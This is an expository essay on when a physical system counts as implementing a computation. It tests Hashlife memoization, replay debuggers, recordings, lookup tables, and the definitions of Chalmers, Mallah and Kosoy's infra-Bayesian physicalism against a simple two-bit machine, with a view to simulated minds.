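When a block's result isn't stored, the program computes it. For a 4 × 4 block, it applies the Life rule to the four central cells. For a larger block, it gets the results of nine overlapping blocks of half the width, groups them into four new blocks, and gets the results of those. Many of these thirteen results will already be stored.

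Hashlife stores an empty universe 2^32 cells wide as only 33 blocks, one for each size. In the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Tomas Rokicki described using it to run patterns for trillions of generations as they grew to billions of cells. The program applies the Life rule only inside 4 × 4 blocks, and otherwise fetches stored results and fits them together. Only 65,536 such blocks are possible, so if it never discards a result, it applies the rule to at most 262,144 cells, however big the universe is and however long it lasts.

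Suppose two small patterns collide in the same way in a thousand identical blocks. The simulated world contains a thousand collisions, but the program works through one and reuses its result for the other 999. Gosper wrote that "configurations do not actually evolve" in this system. He also points out that a reused block may come from a later simulated time than the place that reuses it, so the program could work through a collision on Friday and reuse its result for one on Monday.

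The amount of computation that a fetch replaces also varies within a run. A fetch for a 4 × 4 block replaces one step of four cells, which is hardly more work than a logic gate does, while a fetch for a block 1,024 cells wide replaces 256 steps of more than a quarter of a million cells. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether Hashlife as a whole runs the Game of Life, because it does so only in some places and at some scales.

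Large Life patterns are often engineered so that streams of moving patterns act as the signals of a computer. *gospers hierarchy of needs*, a 2016 blog post, observes that Hashlife then becomes in effect a direct, table-driven implementation of the higher-level machine. Hashlife might fetch nearly everything that happens among the cells and still go through that machine's states one at a time, so the machine would be running even though most of its cells were not being computed. In *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a forum writer suggests that the processing relevant to a simulated mind would also be in the larger patterns and not in the simple cell rule. This may be right, but that processing would be run only until a whole sequence of the higher-level machine's steps recurs in identical blocks, because Hashlife can then fetch that sequence too.

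### Would anyone inside notice?

Philosophers seem to have written little about memoized runs in particular. Most of the discussion is in blog posts and forum threads, where writers usually raise the cases without settling them.

In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr asks whether self-aware beings in a Life grid could feel that Hashlife was skipping steps. He thinks not, because the rules of their universe haven't changed. He then imagines a universe that provably winds down to a known final state, so a program could jump straight from the first state to the last. He thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree. So either Hashlife is unsuitable for simulating such beings or, it seems, nobody needs to run the simulation at all. Regehr concludes that something is "fundamentally fishy" about simulating self-aware entities, and he prefers the view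 that every mathematically describable world already exists.

The beings' inability to notice the skipped steps doesn't show that they have any experiences during them. Nobody would notice the single jump to the end either, because the program computes no one in between. A difference of degree can also matter, since fetching the next state of one cell leaves almost all of the computation in place, while jumping to the final state leaves none.

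A commenter on Regehr's post says that Hashlife doesn't genuinely simulate Life because it skips steps, but proposes that a death in the simulation has happened if someone could retrieve information about it. Hashlife does allow this. To show a given cell at a given time, it works down through the blocks and computes any results it lacks. But anyone with the first state and the rule can also retrieve the information by running the simulation, so on this proposal the death would have happened before the program started.

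### Executing the instructions again

A program that crashes once in a thousand runs is hard to repair, because the crash may depend on exactly when someone pressed a key or a network message arrived. Record-and-replay debuggers deal with this by logging whatever reaches the program from outside, including keystrokes, network data and clock readings. To reproduce the crash, the debugger restarts the program and supplies the logged inputs at the same points. The processor executes the program's instructions again and recomputes the intermediate states.

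Suppose the two-bit box starts at (0,1) and its logged inputs are 0, 1, 0. The lamps go to (1,1), stay there for a tick and then go to (1,0). In the replay, the gate works at every tick. If someone forces both lamps dark after the first tick, the box goes to (0,1) and then (1,1), which is correct for the remaining inputs. A tape of the lamps would still have shown (1,1) and then (1,0).

If a programmer changes a value while replaying a program in a debugger, the program may try to read a file that it never opened in the original run, and the log won't contain the data it needs. But each state still depends on the one before it, so re-execution is another instance of the computation, and the least doubtful of the disputed cases.

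Regehr describes Time Warp, a method for dividing a simulation among several processors. Each processor may run ahead of the others, and if it receives a message that it should have processed earlier, it restores an earlier state and continues from there. Badly timed messages could make a simulated person suffer the same injury two or more times, or die and then survive in the second version. The discarded version was a real run on inputs that turned out to be wrong, although it is not part of the final history.

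In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk he presents as entertainment, Aaronson describes a quantum computer that simulates someone's brain and then undoes every step to clear its memory. He asks whether the brain has its experiences a second time during the reversal, or has none at all, since the two halves together leave the computer as it started.

The second suggestion can't be right about the computation. After three ticks from (0,1), the two-bit machine is back where it started, and it has plainly run. Undoing its steps takes a different rule, which works out each earlier state from the later one:

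- old b = new a
- old a = new a XOR new b

A box that applies this rule goes through the cycle in reverse. It passes through the same states, but it is running the inverse machine, so the backward half isn't a second instance of the forward half. Whether the backward half brings back the experiences is a separate question.

### Fetching by time or by content

The LessWrong post *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, by asr, starts with someone torturing a man, John Smith, and then restoring him to his earlier condition. In the next case, a computer simulates his brain under torture. After that, the computer only loads the stored states into memory one by one, then loads encrypted versions whose key nobody has, and finally loads versions encrypted so that they are just random bytes. Asr is fairly sure that the first case is wrong and the last is harmless, but can't find a clear point where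 the cases stop being wrong.

Many of the replies draw the line where the computing stops. One commenter objects that a computer could choose at random, at every step, whether to calculate the next brain state or read a saved copy. The states would be the same either way, and no outside observer could tell which it had done. A moral distinction would then depend on an implementation choice with no physical consequences.

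Other commenters answer that a calculation and a replay respond differently to interference. If a cosmic ray alters one state, a calculation carries the error forward, whereas a replay overwrites it with the next saved state. We can test this with a two-bit box that tosses a coin at every tick to decide whether to compute its next state with its gate or read it from its tape. If someone switches a lamp, the effect lasts until the box next uses the tape. The box has therefore done a series of short runs, separated by states copied from the tape.

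A memoized box doesn't have these splices, even if it fetches at every tick, because its store supplies the entry for the current state, whereas the tape supplies the entry for the current time. If someone switches the lamps from (0,1) to (1,0), the memoized box fetches the state that follows (1,0). Its store is a transition table that it fills in as it goes. So if a box with a transition table runs the two-bit machine, the memoized box does too, at least when we specify the machine by the states of its lamps. The fetch that returned 55 also selected its entry by content, but it replaced the entire calculation.

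A comment on asr's post applies a similar distinction to experience. The commenter assumes that if a table covers a whole brain or a large region, the experience happens once, when someone generates the table, and later lookups probably add nothing. If the tables cover single neurons or small groups, each simulation probably involves some experience. The commenter is tentative and gives no exact size at which lookups stop adding experience.

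### Three ways to count

We could count an instance for each time a machine executes the steps, for each place where it uses the result, or only for the first time anyone computes it. These rules give different counts for the Fibonacci program. The table shows how many times fib(2) occurs under each rule, assuming nobody had computed it before the first of these runs.

| Rule | Plain recursion | Memoized, empty store | Second request, store kept |
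|---|---|---|---|
| Count executed steps | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Count uses of a result | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Count only the first computation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The memoized program calls fib(2) only twice, but it reuses the results built from fib(2) to compute further results. Counting every path from fib(2) to the final result gives 34 again.

If we count executed steps, which computations happened can depend on the order in which the program works. The memoized program works out fib(8) on the way to fib(9) and fetches it for fib(10). If it handled fib(8) before fib(9), it would work out fib(8) for fib(10) and fetch it for fib(9). In a Hashlife universe with two identical towns, the program might compute the events in whichever town it reaches first and fetch them for the other. The rule also counts redundant work. Aaronson imagines a computer that runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority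 vote to correct errors, and he asks whether this creates three consciousnesses.

Aaronson tentatively answers that it does only if the three runs are tied to different irreversible physical events of a certain quantum kind. This doesn't help with memoization, which the talk doesn't mention. He also suggests that a conscious system may need to lack any clean digital description that an outsider could copy and use to predict it. An ordinary computer has such a description whether it calculates a step or retrieves a stored result.

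Counting each use of a stored result as an instance avoids the problem with the two towns, but it gives far too many instances. Nine additions would count as 88, and a loop that fetched the stored value of fib(10) a million times would count as running the whole calculation a million times, though it did no addition. In asr's puzzle, each reading of a file of stored brain states would be as bad as the original simulation.

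Some people would count only the first computation, at least for experiences. A commenter on asr's post has the instinct that each mental state happens only once, however often someone redoes the calculation. In *Time panpsychism and substrate independence*, another LessWrong writer doubts that people in a repeated simulation are conscious twice. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues, on ethical and epistemological grounds, that two brains in identical states have two experiences.

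The rule that only the first run of a computation counts has little to recommend it. Whether a machine was running a program would depend on whether some other machine, anywhere, had run it before. If two machines far enough apart ran it at about the same time, then under relativity, there would be no fact about which ran it first. The rule would also mean that a debugger's replay didn't run the program, even though the processor executed every instruction.

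Counting executed steps is the best of these rules for computations, provided we say what a step is. The rule's results depend on the order of work, which isn't so strange outside a simulated town. An accountant who copies a subtotal into five reports has added it up once, for whichever report she happened to write first. This dependence is troubling only if the computation is someone's life. One commenter on asr's post imagines an AI that uploads everyone and saves computation by memoizing their brain states, until lookups replace nearly all human activity. The commenter isn't sure that this would be as good as simulating everyone in full, even if the savings allowed many more years of happy life.

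## Which of these cases pass the formal definitions of implementation?

Chalmers's revised definition includes the test that decided most of the cases so far, which is to switch a lamp and watch what happens next. Putnam's rock and the lamps of a taped box both fail this test, but Chalmers noticed that an ordinary wristwatch can pass it if it also has a knob.

### A watch with a knob

Chalmers uses *clock* for anything that reliably moves through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and *dial* for anything that stays in whichever state someone puts it in. To get the two-bit machine without input, take a clock whose states never repeat and a knob with two positions. Leave the knob at 1 and use this mapping:

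| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knob at 1 | (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| Knob at 2 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The top row follows the machine's cycle. The state (0,0) never occurs, but this system has possible states that map to it, whereas Putnam's rock had none. If someone had set the knob to 2, the system would have been in one of those states and stayed among them. Every row of the machine's rule therefore holds as a strong conditional, and the watch counts as an implementation. Relabelling the bottom row as (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) makes the same watch an implementation of the NAND twin.

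The trick works for every finite automaton without input, because extra knob positions can stand in for any states that the run never reaches. (Chalmers assumes that the clock never stops, so that there is no last state with nothing after it.)

A tape player also works as a clock, because its tape advances whatever the lamps show. With a volume knob to serve as the dial, it too passes the definition, under a mapping that uses the tape's position and the knob's setting and ignores the lamps. The definition requires only that some mapping works, so failing under the obvious mapping doesn't exclude the recording.

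According to Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, philosophers had generally assumed that counterfactuals decisively refuted arguments like Putnam's, and Chalmers had at first presented counterfactuals as sufficient to refute them. Chalmers then found a counterexample, which he attributed to the simplicity of the automata. An automaton without input can only follow one or a few sequences of states, each leading into a loop, and a system with a clock and a dial can easily match that.

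### Keeping a record of the inputs

When an automaton takes input, the same state can lead to different next states depending on that input. A watch moves to the same next state whether or not someone presses a button, so that next state would have to map to two different formal states at once.

A memory that keeps every input so far avoids this problem. Each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can map that state to the one the two-bit machine would have reached. A dial again handles other starting states. Chalmers shows that any system with such a memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the system's input-output behaviour. His device that always outputs zero therefore implements the exhaustive prime-checker once it has an input recorder and a dial. Two people who behave alike would likewise implement the same automata if each carried a video camera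 and a dial.

The tree of replies in McDermott's argument works in the same way, because each position in the tree records everything typed so far. Chalmers accepts that a giant lookup table might implement every automaton with the right outputs. He raises the doubt that a finite table runs out, so the conditionals fail where the table ends, but he then asks whether a person with a finite lifetime has the same problem.

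Restrictions on the inputs and outputs don't help much. Sprevak points out that if they can be mapped to any physical states, a thin layer around a rock can supply both. A stricter definition could require the right physical types, so that a word processor has to take keystrokes and produce text. That excludes a brick wall, but it doesn't constrain what happens between the keystrokes and the text, which is where a history table differs from the machine it imitates.

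### States with separate parts

Chalmers concluded that the problem was treating each state as a single unstructured item. He introduced the *combinatorial state automaton*, or CSA, whose state is a list of parts, each with its own value. A rule gives each part's next value as a function of the old values and the input. To implement a CSA, a system must have a distinct physical region for each part. For every combination of values and inputs, being in that combination must also cause the regions to take on the next values the rule specifies.

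The two-bit machine is easy to describe this way, with a and b as the parts and one lamp for each. The watch now fails, because both bits come from the same hand and knob. Two watches in separate regions, one for each bit, also fail. If someone resets the watch for b so that it stands for 0 instead of 1, the next a should be 0, since the new a is the old b, but the reset doesn't affect the watch for a. A separate copy of the input record in each region fails for the same reason.

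The requirement of separate regions, or some similar condition, is essential. Without it, we could take any system that implements the machine as four unstructured states and define "a is 1" as "the system is in one of the two states where a is 1", even though the parts would exist only in the labels.

Chalmers then found a false implementation of CSAs as well. It requires each region to copy everything in the others. In a version for the two-bit machine, each region holds a string of digits, and at every tick both regions replace their strings with region A's old string followed by region B's.

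| Tick | String in region A | String in region B | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0101 | 0101 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 01010101 | 01010101 | 0 | 1 |

We find a by working out what the second half of region A's string stood for in region B one tick earlier. We find b by working out what the two halves of region B's string stood for in their old regions, then applying XOR to the results. The device only copies digits, so all the XORs happen in the mapping.

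It still continues correctly after interference. If someone changes region A's string at tick 1 from 01 to 10, the new string stands for 0, so the state is (0,1). At the next tick both regions hold 1001, which stands for (1,1), as the rule requires. Replacing XOR with NAND in the mapping would give the twin.

The strings double in length at every tick, so after a hundred ticks each would have about 10^30 digits. Chalmers calculated that a three-part version grows about 5 × 10^47 times larger in a hundred steps, so he was confident that no physically realistic system could implement a mind-like CSA in this way. He still thought such systems should not count as implementations, and suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or some condition of causal relevance, but left the details open.

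### What a part may reveal

Mallah uses a weighing scale to show that false implementations needn't be enormous. Two objects, weighing one and two units, can each be on or off the scale, so the pointer shows 0, 1, 2 or 3. If we map 1 and 2 to the bit 1, and 0 and 3 to the bit 0, the scale has apparently computed XOR. If we use eight weights, each twice as heavy as the last, we can map the pointer's position to whether an eight-bit number is prime. The mapping can also let an absent weight stand for 1 in some bit positions, so an empty scale can "compute" that seventeen is prime. The weights are in different places and the computation takes a single step, so the example can't be ruled out by requiring separate regions or by appealing to exponential growth.

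The pointer keeps information that XOR throws away. At 2, it reveals that the heavier object is on the scale and the lighter one isn't. The output of a real XOR gate reveals only that the inputs differed. Mallah turns this into two rules, which apply to whatever physical variables stand for a given part:

- *The rule about the past.* Those variables, together with knowledge of how the system works, must not reveal the earlier values that determined the part's present value, except as far as the formal value itself reveals them.
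- *The rule about the present.* Those variables must not reveal the present values of the other parts.

The live two-bit box passes. Lamp a reveals the previous b, but so does the formal value of a, because the rule copies b into a. Lamp b reveals only whether the previous a and b differed. The watch breaks both rules, because anyone who can see the hand and the knob can work out both bits at every tick. The copied strings also break both rules.

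Applied strictly, the rule about the past might also exclude ordinary computers. Lamp b might glow slightly brighter when the previous a was 1, and a good enough light meter would then reveal that earlier value. Mallah offers an optional amendment for cases like this. We divide the brightness into ranges that don't overlap and treat each range as a single value. "Lit" and "dark" then carry no extra information about the previous a.

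Under the amendment, the two-weight scale sensibly counts as implementing NAND but not XOR, although the mapping for XOR looked no stranger than the one for NAND. A mark between 2 and 3 divides the pointer's readings into two ranges, and the pointer passes the mark only when both objects are on the scale, so the scale with that mark is a NAND gate. XOR needs three ranges, because the readings that map to 1 lie between 0 and 3, and we can tell from a reading of 0 that both objects are absent.

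The rule about the present replaces Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, which he suspected was too strict. For example, a computer with virtual memory may move a value while it runs. Mallah also objects that location, like energy, is a matter of physics and shouldn't be part of the definition of what a system computes.

Mallah's rule needs an exception. Four lamps in a square, with one lit at a time, can encode two bits, where the lit lamp's row gives a and its column gives b. Both bits depend on all four lamps, but swapping the two columns would change b without changing a. Mallah counts the bits as independent because the rows and columns are part of the square's structure and not introduced by the mapping. He wants this exception mainly for quantum mechanics, where the parts of an ordinary computer share one wavefunction.

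Four lamps in a single line would not automatically qualify, which seems odd if the wiring is otherwise the same. Mallah partly addresses this by letting the wiring supply the missing structure, but he warns that this requires checking that trivial systems don't also qualify.

### Monitors, fuses and Bob

A definition can also exclude too much. Suppose a live two-bit box has Mallah's "straightjacket", a monitor that is never triggered. If someone forced the lamps dark, the monitor would switch them to the next logged state, as a tape would. The box and monitor together therefore fail the counterfactual test, even though the gate produces every state in the actual run.

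Mallah's remedy is to leave the monitor out of the mapping and treat its effect as input. This fits the broad notion of input in his earlier paper, *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), where a part takes input whenever the transition rule doesn't fix its next value, so that something outside can change it.

Here each lamp gets an extra input with three values: "leave alone", "force on" and "force off". In the actual run, this input is always "leave alone". If we hold it at "leave alone" and force the lamps dark, the gate correctly keeps them dark. Mallah adds that the mapping may cover only situations in which these inputs have their actual values. They are then no longer inputs, and we have the original machine back.

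The same treatment does not make a recording implement the computation it reproduces. If we take the tape out of the mapping and treat its effect as input, the remaining system is a pair of lamps that light when switched on. The lamps implement a machine that stores whatever value it receives, and they would still do so if the tape held random digits.

Mallah calls a computation that halts for some values "derail-able". If the two-bit box has a fuse that would blow at (0,0), he treats the halt as a value of a third part, which, like any part, must be independent of the others. The box then implements a three-part machine, made up of a, b and the fuse, which is strictly only a close relative of the two-bit machine. The NAND twin with the same fuse also implements the three-part machine, and this result agrees with Klein's dispositional account.

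The example of Bob and his switches limits what counts as a close relative. In a two-bit version, one pair of switches shows (0,1) and a second pair happens to show (1,1), the correct next state. For any other starting state, Bob would have to set the second pair, but he won't be there to do it.

Formally, this looks like a computation that derails on three of the four states, yet Mallah dismisses it as trivial. He doesn't say how many states must work before a relative stops being trivial, and a number probably wouldn't help. In the box with the fuse, the lamps' present values produce their next ones. With Bob absent, the first pair of switches has no effect on the second pair, so the answer is correct only by coincidence or because somebody set it up beforehand.

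### Six versions of the two-bit machine

Neither Chalmers nor Mallah applied his definition to the devices in the next table, so the verdicts there are this report's own application of their criteria. The machine is the one with an input bit u. The Olympia-style version is the lazy box with a checker that also compares the current input with the recorded one.

| Version | What stands for a and b | Goes on correctly after interference? | Are a and b independent? | Implements the machine? |
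|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | The lamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-execution | The lamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording | The lamps | No, the tape overrides the change | Makes no difference | No |
| Olympia-style version | The lamps | Yes, the spare gate takes over | Yes | Yes |
| Transition table | The lamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| History table | The record of inputs so far | Yes, until the table runs out | No, one record reveals both | No |

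The live run and the re-execution differ only in where the input u comes from. Both definitions allow outside influences, such as a log, to determine the input.

The result for the recording depends on which variables we choose. If we use the lamps, the recording fails as soon as someone switches one. If we use the tape's position, it fails because the position can't respond to u. For the machine without input, the position and a knob satisfy every conditional, as the watch did, but the position then determines both bits and all their earlier values, which breaks Mallah's rules. The recording does reproduce the trace of one run, which is all that Bishop claimed to find in every open system.

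The history table also offers a choice of which physical parts to treat as the computation's state. If it shows its results on two lamps, the lamps fail in the same way as the recording's, because switching one of them has no effect on the next lookup, which depends only on the record of inputs. If the record is treated as the state instead, the history table passes the counterfactual test that excluded the recording, because the longer record stands for the correct next state whatever input u comes next, and a dial can cover the other starting states.

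But both bits now come from one stored history. Anyone who can see the record 0, 1, 1 and the dial can work out a, b and all their earlier values. This breaks both of Mallah's rules, the one about the present and the one about the past. Using a single record also breaks Chalmers's requirement of separate regions.

Mallah allows a run to end when the system leaves the states that the mapping covers, so the table's limited length doesn't disqualify it. A table for ten ticks could in principle support a run of ten ticks, but a device that makes a single lookup for all ten inputs couldn't, because it skips the ticks in between.

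The transition table passes because its lamps carry the state and each lookup depends on them. A rule in the wiring may still seem different from a rule in a list of stored entries, and Sprevak argues that CSAs can't capture every such difference. A Turing machine keeps the data on its tape separate from its control, and he thinks this distinction disappears when we rewrite the machine as one long list of parts. The gate box and the table box are likewise the same CSA at the level of the lamps, even though we could change the table box's rule by editing an entry. Chalmers's idea of a uniform mechanism might separate the two boxes if each row counts as its own mechanism, but it might not, since the device looks up every row in the same way.

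The lazy box also passes, though this is harder to accept because its gate does nothing in the undisturbed run. It passes because the lamps show no more than they should and the box continues correctly whatever anyone does to them. Unlike the switches without Bob, the box has a connected gate that takes over reliably. So it counts as running the two-bit machine even on the ticks it copies from the tape, unless one adds something like Barnes's condition.

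Maudlin's original Olympia may do worse than the lazy box. While the armature is moving, its position along the troughs determines Olympia's internal state. If the armature is at the fifty-seventh trough, every earlier trough must have matched the recorded run, so its position also reveals which states and symbols led to the present state. Klara's clockwork need not reveal this history. Olympia therefore seems to break the rule about the past, which gives some formal support to Maloney's comparison of Olympia with the rock.

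Mallah doesn't use this reply to Maudlin, and he may have been wise not to, because Olympia can easily be modified to meet it. As in the lazy box, the builder could add switches that show the program's current state, have the armature set them, and add checkers that activate a copy of Klara if anyone changes the switches.

### Several computations in one box

A system that meets the definition for one machine can also meet it for others. Suppose a dark lamp stands for 1 and a lit lamp for 0. The live two-bit box without input then follows a different rule, in which the new b is 1 if the old bits match and 0 if they differ. The wiring and lamps are unchanged, and this mapping breaks none of Mallah's rules.

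Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, take it as uncontroversial that some fairly simple systems implement several computations at once, even under causal, dispositional or mechanistic constraints on implementation. This worries them because a brain that implements several computations might have several minds. They argue that the brain's surroundings can't determine which computation is the right one, and that physics can do so only if kinds of mental state are identical to kinds of physical state.

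Chalmers expects most systems to implement many automata, and thinks a definition fails only if it implies that every system implements every automaton. On this view, which computations a system implements is an objective matter, even if people choose which ones to talk about. Re-executing the two-bit machine can implement both rules a second time, while the taped lamps respond wrongly to interference under either rule.

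Shagrir would not call the live box a computer on these grounds alone. He agrees with Chalmers that computing requires a kind of organization that different materials can share, but he thinks a computing system must also represent something, and relations within the system must mirror relations in what it represents. On his view, two lamps and an XOR gate on a bench would implement the two-bit machine without computing anything if they represented nothing.

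## Would an agent reasoning about its place in the world find itself in a recording?

Formal definitions of implementation specify which computations a given device runs. An agent that wants to know where it is has the opposite problem, because it knows its own program and has to find where that program runs in the physical world it believes in. A theory of particles and fields doesn't by itself predict what the agent's camera will show next, so the agent also needs a rule for locating its program in the physics. Any such rule has implications for whether recordings of the program count as instances of it, and two rules that researchers have worked out in detail count them more readily than one might expect.

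### Looking for one's own program

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory of this kind called *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Filan interviewed Kosoy about it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

In the usual mathematical model of a learning agent, a fixed boundary separates the agent from everything else, and all the agent's hypotheses are about its own actions and observations. To turn the laws of physics into such a hypothesis, the agent must add *bridge rules*, which translate the state of the world into observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera.

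Kosoy objects that bridge rules are extremely complicated, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will reason badly. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. "All pixels are black" is a very simple event in terms of the agent's observations, so the agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever the pixels go black. A physicist would dismiss this, because nothing in the laws of physics picks out that camera.

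Kosoy's agent instead has hypotheses about the world as a whole, with no special place for itself. It knows its own source code and looks for that code running somewhere in the world a hypothesis describes. If the code is running on a certain input, the agent expects to see that input.

On Kosoy's account, the world runs a program if the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose an agent will raise its left or right hand when it sees a red room. It considers the case where its program outputs "left" for that input and the case where it outputs "right". If a hypothesis implies different physical worlds in the two cases, then under that hypothesis the agent will see a red room. If the physical world would be the same in both, the agent can't be sure that its program runs on that input anywhere.

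Like switching a lamp on the two-bit box, this test relies on what would have happened otherwise. With the box, we imagine a different physical state and see what the box would do next. Kosoy instead asks us to imagine that the program itself has a different result, much as if 7 × 9 were 64, and to see what would change in the world.

### Physics and arithmetic in one belief

The theory puts beliefs about physics and about the results of programs into a single object. The table's last column shows what each symbol covers when there is only one program and one physical bit.

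| Symbol | Meaning | With one program and one physical bit |
|---|---|---|
| R | The programs under consideration | One program |
| Σ | The possible outputs | 0 and 1 |
| Γ = Σ^R | The *computational universes*, each of which assigns an output to every program | "It outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" |
| Φ | The possible states or histories of the physical universe | "The bit is 0" and "the bit is 1" |
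| Θ ∈ □(Γ × Φ) | A joint belief about computations and physics | Which physical bit goes with which output |
| 2^Γ | All sets of computational universes | {0}, {1}, {0,1} and the empty set |
| elΓ | All pairs of a computational universe and a set that contains it | 0 with {0} or {0,1}, and 1 with {1} or {0,1} |

At most one computational universe gives every program the right output. The agent considers the others because it hasn't worked out what every program outputs. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but Kosoy told Filan that assigning them one does no harm, since nothing the agent observes could contradict it.

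A belief in □(Γ × Φ) is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. For example, an agent may know the pattern in the even-numbered bits of a sequence and know nothing about the odd-numbered ones. Its set then includes every distribution that fits the pattern. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, where one doesn't know what probabilities to assign. For technical reasons, the set also includes *contributions*, which are like distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1.

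The *bridge transform* takes the joint belief Θ and adds a set α of computational universes, which represents what the physical world reveals about computations. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the program is running (Kosoy and Appel say "realized"). If some members give it different outputs, the physical world doesn't determine the output, and the program isn't fully running.

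In symbols, the result is Br(Θ) ∈ □^c(Γ × 2^Γ × Φ), where the small c means that the set need not include any full distribution. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

- `supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ`
- `pr_{Γ×Φ} χ_{elΓ×Φ} (s × id_{2^Γ×Φ})_* θ ∈ Θ`, for any `s: Γ → Γ`

The condition on supp θ, the combinations to which θ gives any probability, requires the actual computational universe to be in α. In the other condition, the function s replaces each computational universe with another, χ drops any case where the replacement isn't in α, and pr discards α. What remains must be something the agent already considers possible. So if we can't tell from the physical world whether an output is 0 or 1, we can swap one for the other without reaching a combination of output and physics that the agent has ruled out.

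### Why the agent has to be unsure of the output

The transform gives poor results for an agent with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the physical bit is 0 whatever the program outputs. Nothing in the world then depends on the output, so we would want the transform to allow for the possibility that the program isn't running, which means allowing α to be {0,1}.

Suppose the agent's belief is a single distribution that gives each output a probability of 1/2. The substitution test lets us replace every output with 0. If α is always {0,1}, this produces a belief that the output is certainly 0. The agent's belief gives 0 a probability of only 1/2, so it doesn't include this new belief, and the test fails. Among full distributions, only those with α equal to {0} or {1} pass, and the program then counts as running even though it makes no difference to anything. With beliefs of this kind, more or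 less all programs are generally always running.

An agent with Knightian uncertainty allows every probability from 0 to 1 for the output. Replacing every output with 0 then gives a belief that the agent already allows, so the test succeeds.

This is also why it makes little sense to ask an agent that knows arithmetic whether the universe is running 2 + 2. The agent can't seriously consider a world in which the answer is 5, so the physical world always reveals the answer. The transform therefore counts 2 + 2 as running.

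### Computed, copied or constant

With one unknown output bit, the agent's belief about physics reduces to two distributions over the physical bit, one if the output is 0 and one if it is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the transform allows for "the program isn't running" is 1 minus the *total variation distance* between these distributions. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

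| Where the physical bit comes from | Bit if the output is 0 | Bit if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device computes it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A device copies it from a correct record of the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A device copies it from the record but makes an error one time in ten | 0, with probability 0.9 | 1, with probability 0.9 | 0.2 |
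| A device copies it from the record and flips it if a coin lands heads | 0 or 1, with equal probability | 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1 |

To check the computed bit against the definition, suppose the output is 0, the bit is 0 and α is {0,1}. Changing the output to 1 while the bit stays 0 gives a combination that the agent has ruled out. So α can't be {0,1}, and the program must be running. For the constant bit, the same change gives a combination that the agent allows, so the program may not be running.

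If the agent believes that the record holds the program's output and that the device copies it correctly, it expects the copied bit to match the output, whether that is 0 or 1. This gives the same Θ as for the computed bit. The bridge transform depends only on Θ, so its result is the same for a device that computes the answer and one that copies it.

A fuller description of the device, including its gates, tape and reading head, wouldn't help. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding physical detail can only rule out possibilities about which programs are running. If the physical state determines the output, the program counts as running however that output was produced.

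This verdict is often harmless, because Φ can describe the entire history of the universe. If one machine ran the program on Monday and another copied the answer on Friday, the universe did run the program. But to ask about Friday's device alone, we have to leave Monday's run out of Φ, and then copying counts as running.

The coin in the last row is a small version of the encrypted brain states in asr's puzzle. If Φ includes only the scrambled bit, the output makes no difference to Φ. But if Φ also includes how the coin landed, anyone could recover the output from the two together, and the program again counts as running.

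### Records of answers and records of steps

The transform does distinguish a run from a record that contains only its final answer. Take the two-bit machine with an input, and suppose its tenth input is 0, so the final b is 1 exactly when the lamps differed after nine ticks. Let R contain two programs, one that outputs the value of a after nine ticks and one that outputs the value of b at the same point. The agent doesn't know either result.

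If the physical world contains only a record that the final b was 1, then α is {(0,1), (1,0)}, because the record shows that the lamps differed but not which one was lit. In a live run, the lamps also show a and b after nine ticks, so α has a single member. A complete tape of the lamps shows the same thing, so by this standard a full recording does as well as the original box and a stored answer does worse.

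A history table has a correct row for every one of the 1,024 possible strings of ten inputs, whereas the box reveals only the output for the string it receives. For an agent that knows only that the rows are correct, the physical world depends on all 1,024 outputs, so under the transform all 1,024 programs count as running, even while the table sits unused on a shelf. This holds whether the box or the clerk's shortcut filled the table.

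An object can also show the answer to a calculation without looking like a computer. Sixty-three cups arranged in seven rows of nine show the answer to 7 × 9 as well as a calculator does.

These verdicts are hard to accept as an account of what a device is doing, since neither the table nor the cups apply a rule to anything. They are more plausible as an account of which mathematical facts have left a trace in the physical world, and an agent with Kosoy's aims might need nothing more. But to tell whether a playback is another run, we need to know how each state comes about, and the transform leaves that out by design.

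A record that is correct by chance shows how much depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a coin toss sets the bit, and the bit happens to match the program's output. An agent that knows only about the coin believes that the bit would have been the same whatever the output was, so it can't conclude that the program is running. An agent that also believes the bit matches must conclude that the program is running, because a bit that matches determines the output. The bit and its history are the same in both cases. But to justify believing that the bit matches, the agent would need another way to find out the output, such as running the program.

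### Running or not running

The transform determines only which outputs the world reveals, not how many times a program runs. In Kosoy's view, "there's no such thing as number of copies." She told Filan that it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of an agent with a certain input or eighty. Her example is an AI running on two servers in different rooms. The servers could be moved into the same room, then replaced with a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. Kosoy sees no clear point at which two copies become one, and asks whether thicker wires would also make more copies.

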